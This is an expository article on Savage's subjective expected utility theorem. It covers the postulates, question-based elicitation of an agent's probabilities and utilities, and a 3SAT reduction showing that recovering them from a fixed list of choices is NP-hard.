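# Recovering beliefs and utilities from consistent preferences: why it is computationally hard

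## Savage's theorem and the idea of a hard problem

Savage's theorem, a result in decision theory, connects the preferences of an agent (anything that makes choices) with its beliefs and values. The American statistician Leonard J. Savage published it in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. He proved that an agent whose preferences obey seven postulates chooses as if it had one probability function (how likely it takes each possibility to be) and one utility function (how much it values each result), and as if it always picked the option with the highest expected utility. Working out those two functions from the preferences is a separate, computational problem. For some ways of describing the preferences, no fast algorithm solves it in every case, even if the observer knows that both functions exist. This conclusion assumes that two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, differ,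 which is widely believed but unproved.

Most earlier work assumed one of the two functions and derived the other. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) describes the two older strands. Bruno de Finetti derived probabilities from betting behaviour, assuming it was known how much the bettor values money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utilities from choices between lotteries with known chances. In 1926 Frank Ramsey had sketched a way to derive both, but few people knew of it before Savage built his own, quite different system, which starts from preferences alone.

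### States, outcomes and acts

Gaifman and Liu (2018) retell one of Savage's examples, about making an omelet, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still in its shell, that may be good or rotten. The cook has three options.

| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
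| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

The two right-hand columns are the states. A state is one complete way the uncertain facts might turn out, and an event is any set of states. The cells hold the outcomes, which are what the agent ends up with. Each row is an act, which is an option described by a function that assigns an outcome to each state. The agent's preferences are a ranking of acts, with ties allowed.

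### The seven postulates

Under the first postulate, P1, the agent can compare any two acts, and its comparisons are transitive, meaning that if it likes *g* at least as much as *f*, and *h* at least as much as *g*, then it likes *h* at least as much as *f*.

P2, which Savage called the sure-thing principle, requires the agent to ignore states in which two acts give the same outcome. Pawitan and Lee illustrate it with a race between horses A, B and C. One ticket pays $100 if A wins, another pays $100 if B wins, and neither pays anything if C wins. An agent that prefers the first ticket must still prefer it if both tickets are changed to pay $100 when C wins as well, because the change affects both tickets in the same way.

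People often break this rule. The economist Maurice Allais offered a choice between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the certain sum. He then offered a choice between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000, and most people choose the chance at the larger prize. Both problems can be described as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Within each problem, the two options pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and the payoffs on tickets 1 to 11 are the same in both problems. P2 therefore requires anyone who prefers the certain $500,000 in the first problem to prefer the 11% chance of $500,000 in the second, and no probability and utility functions can reproduce the common pair of answers. Savage first answered as most people do, then changed his second answer and called the original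 an error.

P3 and P4 separate belief from value. P3 requires that an agent who prefers $100 to nothing unconditionally also prefers it on the supposition that horse A wins, or on any other supposition that makes a difference to its choices. This is a substantive demand because, as Pawitan and Lee point out for insurance, the worth of money to a person may depend on their health. P4 requires that an agent who would rather win $100 if B happens than if A happens has the same preference between the events for a $200 prize, or any other prize worth having. Its choice of event then shows only which event it thinks more likely.

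P5 excludes the agent that is indifferent to everything: it must prefer some outcome to some other.

P6 is a continuity condition. If the agent strictly prefers one act to another, it must be possible to divide the states into finitely many events, each so small that changing either act's outcome on any one of them, to any other outcome, leaves the preference unchanged. P6 therefore rules out infinitely good or bad outcomes and requires that the states can be divided ever more finely. Two states of an egg are too few, but each can be split as finely as one likes if the description also includes the results of a long enough run of coin tosses.

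P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. Under P7, if the agent likes every outcome *g* could give in an event at least as much as it likes *f* given that event, then it likes *g* at least as much as *f* given that event. The same holds with "at most" in place of "at least".

### What Savage proved

Suppose an agent's preferences satisfy all seven postulates. Then there is a probability function *P* over events and a utility function *u* over outcomes such that the agent likes act *f* at least as much as act *g* exactly when SEU(*f*) ≥ SEU(*g*). Here SEU stands for subjective expected utility:

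SEU(*f*) = Σₛ *P*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*))

The expected utility of an act *f* is the sum, over all states *s*, of the agent's probability for *s* times the utility of the outcome that *f* gives in *s*. With infinitely many states, an integral replaces the sum. A pair (*P*, *u*) is a representation of the given preferences if its expected utilities reproduce them.

Suppose a cook thinks the sixth egg has a 90% chance of being good. The cook assigns a utility of 1 to the six-egg omelet, 0.95 to the six-egg omelet with a saucer to wash, 0.8 to the plain five-egg omelet, 0.75 to each of the two remaining outcomes, and 0 to the ruined omelet. Breaking the egg into the bowl has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Breaking it into the saucer has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.93, and throwing it away has 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.755. The cook therefore prefers the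 saucer, with the bowl as second choice.

The probability function in Savage's theorem is unique. The utility function is unique up to its scale and zero point, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperature on different scales. If *u* works, so does *a* · *u* + *b* for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. Because the probabilities add up to 1, this change turns every act's expected utility from SEU into *a* · SEU + *b*, which leaves the ranking of acts the same. An observer can therefore pick one good and one bad outcome and fix their utilities at 1 and 0. A bet on an event is the act that gives the good outcome if the event occurs and the bad one otherwise, so its expected utility on this scale is the event's probability. These uniqueness results assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. If utility is state-dependent, meaning that it is assigned to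 each pair of state and outcome, the observer can no longer separate beliefs from values using preferences alone.

Uniqueness also depends on a very rich set of acts, which P6 guarantees. Gaifman and Liu observe that in the omelet problem, the cook's preferences constrain the probabilities and utilities without determining them. Suppose a second cook gives the egg only a 70% chance of being good, and values the six-egg omelet with a saucer at 0.9, the plain five-egg omelet at 0.6 and the last two outcomes at 0.5. The expected utilities are then 0.78 for the saucer, 0.7 for the bowl and 0.53 for throwing the egg away. Both cooks rank the acts in the same order, so someone who saw only the ranking could not tell which cook it came from.

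With finitely many states, a representation may not even exist. Savage derived a ranking of events by likelihood from the earlier postulates, but Gaifman and Liu cite a 1959 result by Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showing that some such rankings, over as few as five states, obey all the natural rules of comparative likelihood and still match no assignment of numerical probabilities. For computational purposes, it is simplest to require the theorem's conclusion directly and call preferences consistent if at least one representation of them exists.

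### From existence to computation

Extraction is the task of computing a representation from preferences. Savage had little reason to worry about how much computation this takes, because his agent was ideal, with unlimited powers of deduction. Gaifman and Liu report that such an agent should know the answer to every decidable mathematical question. Savage's proof contains the beginnings of a procedure for measuring the probability and utility functions, but he offered the proof to show that these functions exist and did not count the procedure's steps.

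The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern is simpler than Savage's because the probabilities are known and only the utilities must be found. Lopez-Wild points out in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* that, when there are infinitely many outcomes, the classical theorem guarantees that a utility function exists but gives no algorithm for finding it. A scientist who wants to predict someone's choices by calculating expected utilities needs the function itself. Lopez-Wild proves that an algorithm with access to the person's preferences can compute it, given a suitable continuity condition. This establishes computability, which means that some finite procedure exists, however slow. Lopez-Wild leaves to future work whether the procedure can be efficient and whether Savage's theorem, where the probabilities are also unknown, has a computable version.

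Earlier work on Savage and computational efficiency has mostly concerned the agent. In *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) argue that obeying Savage's postulates is often beyond any real decision-maker. A shopper choosing a bundle from just ten goods faces 1,024 possible bundles, and P1 requires a complete ranking of them. Bossaerts et al. also reject the usual defence that the agent need only behave *as if* it maximised expected utility, because if the maximisation is intractable, an agent whose choices always match it has solved an intractable problem. The agent goes from beliefs and utilities to a choice, while an observer has only the choices and must infer the beliefs and utilities from them, so a limit on one does not automatically apply to the other.

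### Fast algorithms, NP and RP

Computer scientists judge an algorithm's speed by how its number of steps grows with the size *n* of the input, roughly the number of symbols needed to write it down. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it never takes more than *k* · *n*ᶜ steps, for some fixed numbers *k* and *c*. The class P contains the yes/no problems that such algorithms solve. At a billion steps a second, an algorithm that takes *n*³ steps handles an input of size 100 in a thousandth of a second, while one whose steps grow exponentially, as 2ⁿ, takes about 40 trillion years. In what follows, "fast" and "tractable" mean polynomial time.

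A standard example of a problem with no known fast algorithm is 3SAT. Its input is a logical formula made of clauses, where each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. For example:

(*x* or *y* or not *z*) and (not *x* or *z* or *w*) and (not *y* or not *z* or not *w*)

The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Here they can, with *x* and *z* true and *y* and *w* false. Four variables have only 16 possible settings, but each extra variable doubles the number.

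But checking a proposed setting takes only a single pass through the formula. The class NP contains the yes/no problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time; a no answer need not have a short proof. For 3SAT, the proof of a yes answer is the setting itself. 3SAT is also NP-complete, which means that a fast procedure can translate any problem in NP into a 3SAT formula with the same answer. A fast algorithm for 3SAT would therefore give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, whether or not it is in NP itself.

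RP is the corresponding class for algorithms that flip coins. A problem is in RP if some polynomial-time randomised algorithm never returns yes when the true answer is no, and returns yes at least half the time when the true answer is yes. Repeating the algorithm reduces the chance of error, and after 20 independent runs the chance of missing a true yes is below one in a million. Every problem in P is in RP, since an algorithm need not use its coin flips. Every problem in RP is in NP, because a sequence of coin flips that leads the algorithm to yes is a short, checkable proof. So if 3SAT were in RP, RP and NP would be equal.

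Nobody has proved that RP differs from NP. The main reason to expect that it does is that, despite long effort, nobody has found a fast algorithm, with or without coin flips, for any of the many NP-complete problems in logic, scheduling, routing and other areas, even though a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for all. A second reason is that many researchers conjecture that coin flips never turn an intractable yes/no problem into a tractable one. If so, RP equals P, and RP = NP would imply P = NP, which few believe. "RP differs from NP" is a stronger assumption than "P differs from NP", but it is the appropriate one for extraction because an observer can use randomness, and a result that ruled out only methods without coin flips would leave open the possibility of a fast randomized method.

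Hardness in this sense concerns the worst case. A problem is intractable if no fast algorithm solves it for all inputs, though many inputs may still be easy. Bossaerts and colleagues describe an experiment with the knapsack problem, in which people pick the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. All the puzzles had 10 to 12 items, but about 77% of participants solved the easiest ones and about 7% solved the hardest.

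### Deciding and finding

NP and RP are classes of yes/no problems, but extraction requires producing an object. For 3SAT the difference hardly matters, because any fast way to decide whether a formula can be made true would also give a fast way to find a setting of the variables that makes it true. The first step is to check whether the whole formula can be made true. If it can, the first variable is set to true, and a second check determines whether what remains can still be made true. If it can't, the variable is switched to false. The same step is then repeated for each of the other variables. A formula with *n* variables takes at most *n* + 1 checks.

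In other cases, it is easy to show that a solution exists but seems hard to find one. Fast tests can show that a large number is not prime, and hence that it has smaller factors, without revealing any of them. No one knows a fast way for ordinary computers to find the factors.

Extracting beliefs and utilities from consistent preferences is the same kind of problem. If an observer knows that the preferences are consistent, the yes/no question of whether they have a representation is trivial, because the answer is always yes. The observer still has to produce the two functions. Computer scientists call a guarantee about the input, such as consistency here, a promise. An algorithm may rely on the promise, and if the input breaks it, the algorithm may give any output or run forever.

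### Three kinds of input

How hard extraction is depends on the form in which the preferences reach the observer.

The observer has the most freedom when it can name any two acts and learn which one the agent prefers. The work required is then the number of questions plus the computation between them. Savage's framework suits this arrangement because it counts every function from states to outcomes as an act. *Great Expectations. Part I*, a paper on generalised forms of expected utility, treats this as a strong assumption, because the agent must have preferences over many acts that it could never perform. In the omelet problem, for example, one such act turns five good eggs and a rotten one into a good six-egg omelet. Gaifman and Liu doubt that even an ideal agent should have to rank such an impossible act, and they show that the theory needs fewer of these acts than Savage assumed.

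People who study past behaviour, such as historians or economists with a data set, instead have a fixed, finite list of comparisons of the form "the agent chose this act over that one", and cannot add to it. The input size is the length of the list. A finite list usually fits many representations, as with the two cooks, so it would be unreasonable to demand the true one. Extraction only requires finding some pair of functions that reproduces every comparison on the list. The promise is that such a pair exists.

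The third possibility is a program that takes descriptions of two acts and returns the one the agent prefers. An observer who holds the program can run it on any pair of acts that it accepts, and can also read the code. But the size of the observer's input is now the length of the program, and a short program can cover an enormous number of states. If a state consists of the answers to *n* yes/no questions, there are 2ⁿ states. Bossaerts and colleagues give an example with ten securities that each send one of two signals in each of 30 periods, which makes 2³⁰⁰ possible histories. A few lines of code can rank acts that depend on those histories, but a table of the agent's probability for each history would not fit in any computer.

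## Recovering beliefs and utilities by asking questions

An observer who can ask which of any two acts an agent prefers can turn Savage's proof into a procedure for measuring first the agent's probabilities and then its utilities. The procedure takes few questions if there are few states and outcomes.

### Ranking events with bets

Suppose one of four horses, A, B, C and D, will win a race, and there are five possible prizes: a car, a motorcycle, a bicycle, a kettle and nothing. The observer begins with acts that give the same prize whichever horse wins. Six comparisons are enough to find the best and worst prizes. If the car is the best and getting nothing is the worst, the observer gives them utilities 1 and 0.

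Every bet from here on is a bet for the car, so an agent that prefers a bet on A to a bet on B thinks A is more likely to win. Gaifman and Liu point out that this part of the theory needs only two outcomes of unequal value. The traditional method of measuring belief was to find the lowest odds at which a person would still bet. Suppes (2006) recounts in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* that Ramsey thought this method basically sound but inexact, partly because extra money is worth less to people the more they have. Savage's bets avoid this problem because the prize is always the same.

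A ranking of events alone does not determine their probabilities. Suppose the agent's probabilities for A, B, C and D are 0.38, 0.29, 0.20 and 0.13. The four horses form 16 events, including the impossible event and the certain one, and even a complete ranking of all 16 is consistent with any probability for D between 0.10 and 0.20. D's probability must be below 0.20 because the agent ranks A above "C or D" and ranks both B and C above D. A is therefore more than twice as likely as D, and the four probabilities, which sum to 1, exceed five times D's. Similar reasoning gives the lower limit.

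### Dividing the states into equal pieces

To assign numerical probabilities, the observer needs a unit of probability. P6, the postulate that the states can be divided ever more finely, supplies one. To halve an event, Savage first divides it into two main parts and a leftover. Adding the leftover to either main part makes that part at least as likely as the other. He then moves some of the leftover into the main parts and repeats this, so that each leftover is at most half as likely as the one before. By the eleventh division, the leftover has a probability of at most 1/1,024, and the probabilities of the main parts differ by no more than that. Halving the event, then its halves, and so on for *k* levels gives 2ᵏ nearly equally likely pieces.

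The halves become exactly equal only in the limit. To reach that limit, Savage had to assume that any infinite sequence of events can be combined into a single event. Gaifman and Liu prove that the probability function exists and is unique without this assumption. They also construct cases where P6 holds but no event has a probability of exactly 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8. This makes little difference to an observer, because the pieces can still be as close to equal as the observer likes. If each piece has a probability between (1 − ε)/2ᵏ and 1/2ᵏ, then any *j* of them together have a probability within ε of *j*/2ᵏ.

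P6 guarantees that such pieces exist but does not identify them. The philosopher Patrick Suppes (1974) reports in *The Measurement of Belief* that Savage defended the postulate by imagining a coin that the agent believes to be fair for any finite number of tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, which the agent considers equally likely. Calibrating states are states that the agent treats as equally likely and that an observer uses as a unit for measuring probability. The sequences can serve as calibrating states here because a bet on the coin alone pays the same whichever horse wins. *Approximate probability and expectation of gambles* compares a finite set of such "standard events" to the standard weights used with a balance.

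Suppes objected to relying on a coin, because a patient deciding whether to have major surgery does not think about sequences of coin tosses and is not irrational for having no such coin to consider. He concluded that P6 is an assumption about the agent's surroundings, not a requirement of rationality. His objection counts against P6 as a standard for agents, but it matters less for measurement because the observer can supply the coin.

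The agent must still believe that the coin is fair, so that all 1,024 sequences are equally likely. The probabilities of the sequences add up to 1, so 1,023 of them are free, and each case of indifference between two bets supplies one equation. Proving from preferences alone that the sequences are equally likely therefore takes 1,023 such cases. In practice, the observer would test a few and assume the rest.

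### Sixty questions

The observer reads each sequence of tosses as a binary number from 0 to 1,023, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The event "the number is below *j*" then has probability *j*/1,024. To measure the probability that A wins, the observer uses binary search, or bisection. The first choice is between a bet on A and a bet that the number is below 512. Each answer rules out half of the remaining range, and the observer sets the next *j* at the middle of what is left.

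| Question | Chance of winning the coin bet | Bet the agent prefers | Range left for A's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | coin | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | horse A | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | horse A | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | coin | 0.375 to 0.4375 |
| 5 | 0.4063 | coin | 0.375 to 0.4063 |
| 6 | 0.3906 | coin | 0.375 to 0.3906 |
| 7 | 0.3828 | coin | 0.375 to 0.3828 |
| 8 | 0.3789 | horse A | 0.3789 to 0.3828 |
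| 9 | 0.3809 | coin | 0.3789 to 0.3809 |
| 10 | 0.3799 | horse A | 0.3799 to 0.3809 |

The midpoint of the final range, 0.3804, is within 0.0005 of the true value. No method can guarantee this precision for an unknown number in fewer than ten yes/no questions, because there are 1,024 possible ranges and, in the worst case, each answer eliminates only half of those that remain.

Ten questions each about B and C complete the probabilities, since D gets whatever remains. The errors in the other three can add up, so D's probability is known only to within about 0.0015. Ten more questions about D would improve the estimate and test the agent's consistency. If D came out above 0.132 or below 0.128, no probability function would fit the answers. This test is useful because binary search always returns a number, even when the agent has no consistent beliefs to measure.

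The observer finds utilities with the same kind of search. The observer offers a choice between the motorcycle for certain and a coin bet for the car, then uses ten questions to adjust the chance of winning until the agent values the two almost equally. If the agent would exchange the motorcycle for a 55% chance of the car and no less, the motorcycle has a utility of 0.55. The bicycle and the kettle also take ten questions each. The three free probabilities and three free utilities therefore take 60 questions, plus the six used to find the best and worst prizes. With *n* states, *m* outcomes and *k* questions per number, the searches take (*n* + *m* − 3) × *k* questions, with only simple arithmetic between them. Each additional question per number halves the error.

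A sixth prize might be better than the car. In that case, the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reverses the comparison. The observer looks for the probability *x* at which a gamble between the new prize and nothing is as good as the car for certain. The new prize then has a utility of 1/*x*. For example, if an agent finds the car exactly as good as a 50% chance of a boat, the boat has a utility of 2.

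Some outcomes cannot occur in every state. The six-egg omelet, for example, is impossible when the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu therefore have the agent consider an act that gives such an outcome only in an event where it is possible, and the worst outcome everywhere else. If this event has probability 0.4 and the act is as good as a 30% chance of the best outcome, the outcome's utility is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Dividing by 0.4 also multiplies any error in the 0.3 by 2.5, so outcomes that are possible only in unlikely events need more questions.

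In the race, the estimated functions give every act an expected utility within 1/512 of its true value. They therefore correctly rank any two of the 625 ways of assigning prizes to horses if the expected utilities of the two assignments differ by more than 0.004. But a representation must reproduce every preference, including exact ties. MacIver's *A round-tripping problem with expected utility theory* shows that no series of approximations can do this in general. Bisection finds a value exactly only if it is a whole number divided by a power of two, and for a value of 1/3 it continues forever. A procedure that stops and declares two options equal has established only that their values lie in the same narrow range, so it would also declare options equal when they differ slightly.

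MacIver concedes that the problem disappears if all the values are fractions, though he finds this restriction unsatisfying. Limiting the denominators also limits the number of questions needed. Two different fractions with denominators of at most 100 are at least 1/9,900 apart, and 14 questions narrow the range to 1/16,384, which can contain only one such fraction. With this limit, 84 questions recover the agent's probabilities and utilities exactly.

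### Ramsey's route through utilities

Ramsey's 1926 procedure works in the opposite order and needs only one event of probability one half. The agent must not care about the event for its own sake; the textbook's example is whether the number of stars is even. To test a candidate event *N*, the observer picks two prizes that the agent values unequally and offers a choice between two gambles. One gives the better prize if *N* is true and the worse prize if not, and the other does the reverse. If the agent is indifferent, *N* has probability 1/2 for that agent, since at any other probability one gamble would be more likely to give the better prize.

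The observer then looks for a prize *c* that is as good as getting the best prize if *N* and the worst if not, which gives *c* a utility of 1/2. A prize as good as getting *c* if *N* and the worst prize if not has a utility of 1/4, and further steps fill in the scale. Probabilities come last. If the agent is indifferent between prize *a* for certain and a gamble that gives *b* if event *X* happens and *c* if it does not, then

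*P*(*X*) = (*u*(*a*) − *u*(*c*)) / (*u*(*b*) − *u*(*c*)).

For example, if *a*, *b* and *c* have utilities of 0.4, 1 and 0.2, *X* has a probability of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

Savage's procedure uses two prizes and a fine division of events, while Ramsey's uses one event and a fine gradation of prizes. The five prizes in the race are too few for Ramsey's procedure, because none has a utility of exactly 1/2. Sums of money would come closer to the gradation it requires.

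Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, objected that both theories need infinitely many choices, which no experimental subject can make. Their version of Ramsey's method has finitely many outcomes, equally spaced in utility. They also never ask anyone to compare a gamble with a sure thing, because a person may like or dislike gambling itself, and this distorts the comparison when only one option is risky. The subject instead chooses between two gambles on the same event *E*, one giving *x* if *E* happens and *y* if not, the other giving *u* if *E* happens and *v* if not. Writing φ for utility, indifference between them gives

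*P*(*E*) = (φ(*v*) − φ(*y*)) / (φ(*v*) − φ(*y*) + φ(*x*) − φ(*u*)).

With *N* outcomes, this method can record only probabilities of the form *m*/(*m* + *n*), where *m* and *n* are whole numbers below *N*. Davidson and Suppes report that every number between 0 and 1 lies within 1/(*N* + 1) of such a fraction. By that bound, guaranteeing an accuracy of 1/1,000 takes 999 equally spaced outcomes, whereas Savage's procedure gets similar accuracy from ten coin tosses.

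### Where the procedure breaks down

All these methods let the observer choose each question based on earlier answers. An observer who has only a record of past choices cannot do this, and sixty recorded choices may all show the same preference. Fitting beliefs and utilities to such a record is also computationally much harder than bisection.

Asking a question may change the beliefs it is meant to measure. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes offering someone a choice between peace in Syria and a gamble that gives either peace in Syria or the ability to play the piano. Anyone who took the offer seriously would learn that one of the two was going to happen, so their answer would reflect new beliefs rather than the ones they held before.

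The method also requires a set of equally likely pieces. Without a coin or a substitute, the observer of the race has only the ranking of the 16 events and whatever can be learned from acts that combine several prizes. If the agent distrusts the coin, the results will be wrong. For example, if the agent thinks it lands heads 51% of the time and the observer thinks it is fair, the search puts A's probability at about 0.393 instead of 0.38, an error more than ten times the width of the final range.

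Bisection also relies most on the answers people find hardest to give, because each search moves toward the point of indifference. In question 10 of the table, the agent must distinguish a chance of 0.38 from one of 0.3799. If the agent's answers are reliable only when the options differ by at least 0.05 in expected utility, the final error can be slightly above 0.05 no matter how many questions the observer asks.

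Random mistakes cause a different problem, because a wrong answer early in a search eliminates the half of the range that contains the true value. An agent that answers wrongly 10% of the time has a 35% chance of completing one ten-question search without a mistake, and about a 0.2% chance of completing all sixty questions without one. If the mistakes are independent, asking each question nine times and taking the majority answer raises the chance of getting all sixty right to about 95%, but it takes 540 questions. Repetition stops helping close to indifference, where the choices approach an even split. Davidson and Suppes mention an experimental definition of indifference based on this split, in which a subject is indifferent between two options if they accept each half the time.

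The last limit is the number of states. Suppes recalls in his 1974 paper that experiments with only ten basic possibilities produced an impressive number of comparisons between events, and he calls the numbers for 30 to 50 "out of hand". Ten possibilities form 1,024 events and 523,776 pairs of events. Bisection avoids most of this work by measuring each state separately and adding up the results, but it still needs a search for every state except one.

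Twenty yes/no facts give 1,048,576 states, with an average probability of about one in a million. After ten questions per state, the search would show only that nearly all of these probabilities are between 0 and 1/1,024. Measuring a typical probability to within a thousandth of its size takes about 30 questions per state, or about 31 million in total, which is almost a year at one question per second.

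## Why a fixed list of choices is hard to decode

If an observer has only a fixed list of past choices, even deciding whether the list has a representation is NP-hard. This theorem may not have appeared in print in this form, though economists have proved similar theorems about related problems. A further step involving RP extends the result to observers who already know that a representation exists.

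Each entry on the list describes two acts by the outcome each gives in every state. The entry records either that the agent likes the first act at least as much as the second or that the agent strictly prefers the first. Two entries in opposite directions record a tie.

### Unknown beliefs times unknown values

If the observer knows the agent's probabilities, the problem is easy. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, point out that each recorded choice between two gambles then gives a linear inequality in the unknown utilities. Suppose an agent turns down a motorcycle in favour of a fair coin toss between a car and a kettle. Its utilities must satisfy

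0.5 · *u*(car) + 0.5 · *u*(kettle) ≥ *u*(motorcycle).

Linear programming determines in polynomial time whether a set of such inequalities has a solution, and finds one if it does. It also works if the observer knows the utilities and wants the probabilities.

Laboratory experiments often use a randomising device with known probabilities. In field data, the observer usually has to infer the probabilities too (Echenique 2019, *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*). Every term of every inequality is then a product of two unknowns, the probability of a state and the utility of an outcome. Such a system is bilinear, meaning it becomes linear once either set of unknowns is fixed. Polisson and colleagues note that an algorithm can always determine in finitely many steps whether a bilinear system has a solution. That leaves open how many steps it takes, and Echenique and Saito (2015,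 *Savage in the Market*) warn that there is no known efficient algorithm for the kind of nonlinear inequalities these tests produce.

The problem also arises in studies of spending, because a shopper who picks one bundle from everything a budget allows reveals infinitely many comparisons. Polisson and colleagues show that a finite number of them is enough. In their example, a subject divides money between two states on three occasions, choosing payoffs of (2, 5), (6, 1) and (4, 3). The observer keeps only the amounts that appear in these choices, plus zero. Those are the whole numbers from 0 to 6, so a grid of 49 bundles replaces the infinite set. If some increasing utility function explains the choices on the grid, then one also explains them across all the bundles the budgets allow.

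A problem that involves products of unknowns can still be easy. Echenique and Saito consider an investor who buys securities, each of which pays out in only one state. If the investor has divided the budget optimally, the last dollar spent on each security adds the same expected utility. A state's probability multiplied by the utility of one more dollar in that state is therefore proportional to the price of its security. Both factors are unknown, but taking logarithms turns their product into a sum and makes the system linear. The resulting test runs in polynomial time, provided that the investor is risk-averse, so that an extra dollar never adds more utility than the one before it. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using this test to score language models' choices during training, partly because it takes little computation.

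Logarithms do not help with comparisons between whole acts, because each side is a sum of products, and the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms.

A bilinear system, whose constraints contain sums of products, can also force a number to take one of two values, which can stand for "true" and "false". A system of linear inequalities cannot do this, because if two sets of numbers satisfy it, so does their average.

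### Turning a formula into a list of choices

To prove that the problem is NP-hard, it is enough to find a fast way to translate any 3SAT formula into a list of choices that has a representation exactly when some setting of the variables makes the formula true.

The translation starts with a formula with variables *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, in which each clause contains three different variables. (3SAT is still NP-complete with this restriction.) The agent in the translation faces *n* + 5 states. State *e*ᵢ corresponds to variable *v*ᵢ and has an unknown probability *x*ᵢ. The other five, *t*₁ to *t*₅, are calibrating states, each with probability *q*. The *n* + 3 outcomes are the bad outcome 0, the good outcome 1, an outcome *b*, and one outcome *a*ᵢ for each variable.

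The first part of the list is the same for every formula with *n* variables.

| Entry on the list | What it forces |
|---|---|
| The agent strictly prefers 1 for certain to 0 for certain | The observer can set *u*(1) = 1 and *u*(0) = 0 |
| A bet on *t*₁ is as good as a bet on *t*₂, on *t*₃, on *t*₄ or on *t*₅ | All five have the same probability, *q* |
| *b* for certain is as good as a bet on *t*₁ | *u*(*b*) = *q* |
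| *a*ᵢ for certain is as good as a bet on *e*ᵢ | *u*(*a*ᵢ) = *x*ᵢ |
| "*a*ᵢ on *e*ᵢ, *b* on *t*₁ and *t*₂, 0 elsewhere" is as good as "*a*ᵢ on *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, 0 elsewhere" | *x*ᵢ² + 2*q*² = 3*q* · *x*ᵢ |

The third and fourth rows copy probabilities into utilities. An act that gives *a*ᵢ in state *e*ᵢ then has *x*ᵢ times *x*ᵢ in its expected utility, and an equation that was bilinear becomes quadratic. In the last row, the first act gives *a*ᵢ with probability *x*ᵢ, which contributes *x*ᵢ², and *b* with probability 2*q*, which contributes 2*q*². The second act gives *a*ᵢ with probability 3*q* and is worth 3*q* · *x*ᵢ. Moving everything to one side and factoring gives

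(*x*ᵢ − *q*)(*x*ᵢ − 2*q*) = 0.

So *x*ᵢ is either *q*, which stands for false, or 2*q*, which stands for true. Their average, 1.5*q*, does not work because it would make the first act worth 4.25*q*² and the second 4.5*q*².

This encoding works only if *q* is not 0, since otherwise true and false would be the same number. And *q* cannot be 0, because the equation would then become *x*ᵢ² = 0 and every *x*ᵢ would also be 0. All the states would have probability 0, which is impossible because their probabilities add up to 1.

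The second part of the list has one entry for each clause. The entry's form depends on how many of the clause's three literals are negated. In every entry, the agent likes the first bet at least as much as the second.

| Negated literals | Example | First bet | Second bet | Probabilities if the clause is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *v*₁ or *v*₂ or *v*₃ | *e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃ | *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃, *t*₄ | 3*q* against 4*q* |
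| 1 | *v*₁ or not *v*₂ or *v*₃ | *e*₁, *e*₃ | *e*₂, *t*₁ | 2*q* against 3*q* |
| 2 | *v*₁ or not *v*₂ or not *v*₃ | *e*₁, *t*₁, *t*₂ | *e*₂, *e*₃ | 3*q* against 4*q* |
| 3 | not *v*₁ or not *v*₂ or not *v*₃ | *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃, *t*₄, *t*₅ | *e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃ | 5*q* against 6*q* |

The states of the unnegated variables go into the first bet and those of the negated variables into the second. Calibrating states adjust the balance so that the first bet falls short by exactly *q* when all three literals are false. Making any literal true closes the gap, either by adding *q* to the first bet or by removing *q* from the second. The entry therefore holds exactly when the clause is true. There are five calibrating states because of the last row.

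The formula can be made true exactly when the list has a representation. Suppose some setting makes the formula true, with *k* variables true and the rest false. Let *q* = 1/(*n* + *k* + 5), give *e*ᵢ probability 2*q* if its variable is true and *q* if it is false, and set *u*(*b*) = *q* and *u*(*a*ᵢ) = *x*ᵢ. The probabilities add up to 1 because the true variables contribute 2*k* units of *q*, the false ones *n* − *k*, and the calibrating states 5. Every entry on the list then holds. Conversely, suppose the list has a representation. After rescaling the utilities, each *x*ᵢ must be *q* or 2*q*, and reading *q* as false and 2*q* as true gives a setting that makes every clause true.

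The translation is also fast. A tie takes two entries, so a formula with *L* clauses gives 4*n* + 11 + *L* entries, each comparing two acts over *n* + 5 states. A formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses becomes a list of 841 entries over 105 states. The list is short enough to print, but the variables have about 10³⁰ possible settings.

### A worked example

The formula "*v*₁ or not *v*₂ or *v*₃" gives a list of 24 entries over eight states. It is true, for example, when *v*₁ and *v*₂ are true and *v*₃ is false. Here *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, so *q* = 1/10. The states *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ have probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the five calibrating states have 0.1 each, for a total of 1. The utilities are 0.1 for *b*, 0.2 for *a*₁ and *a*₂, and 0.1 for *a*₃.

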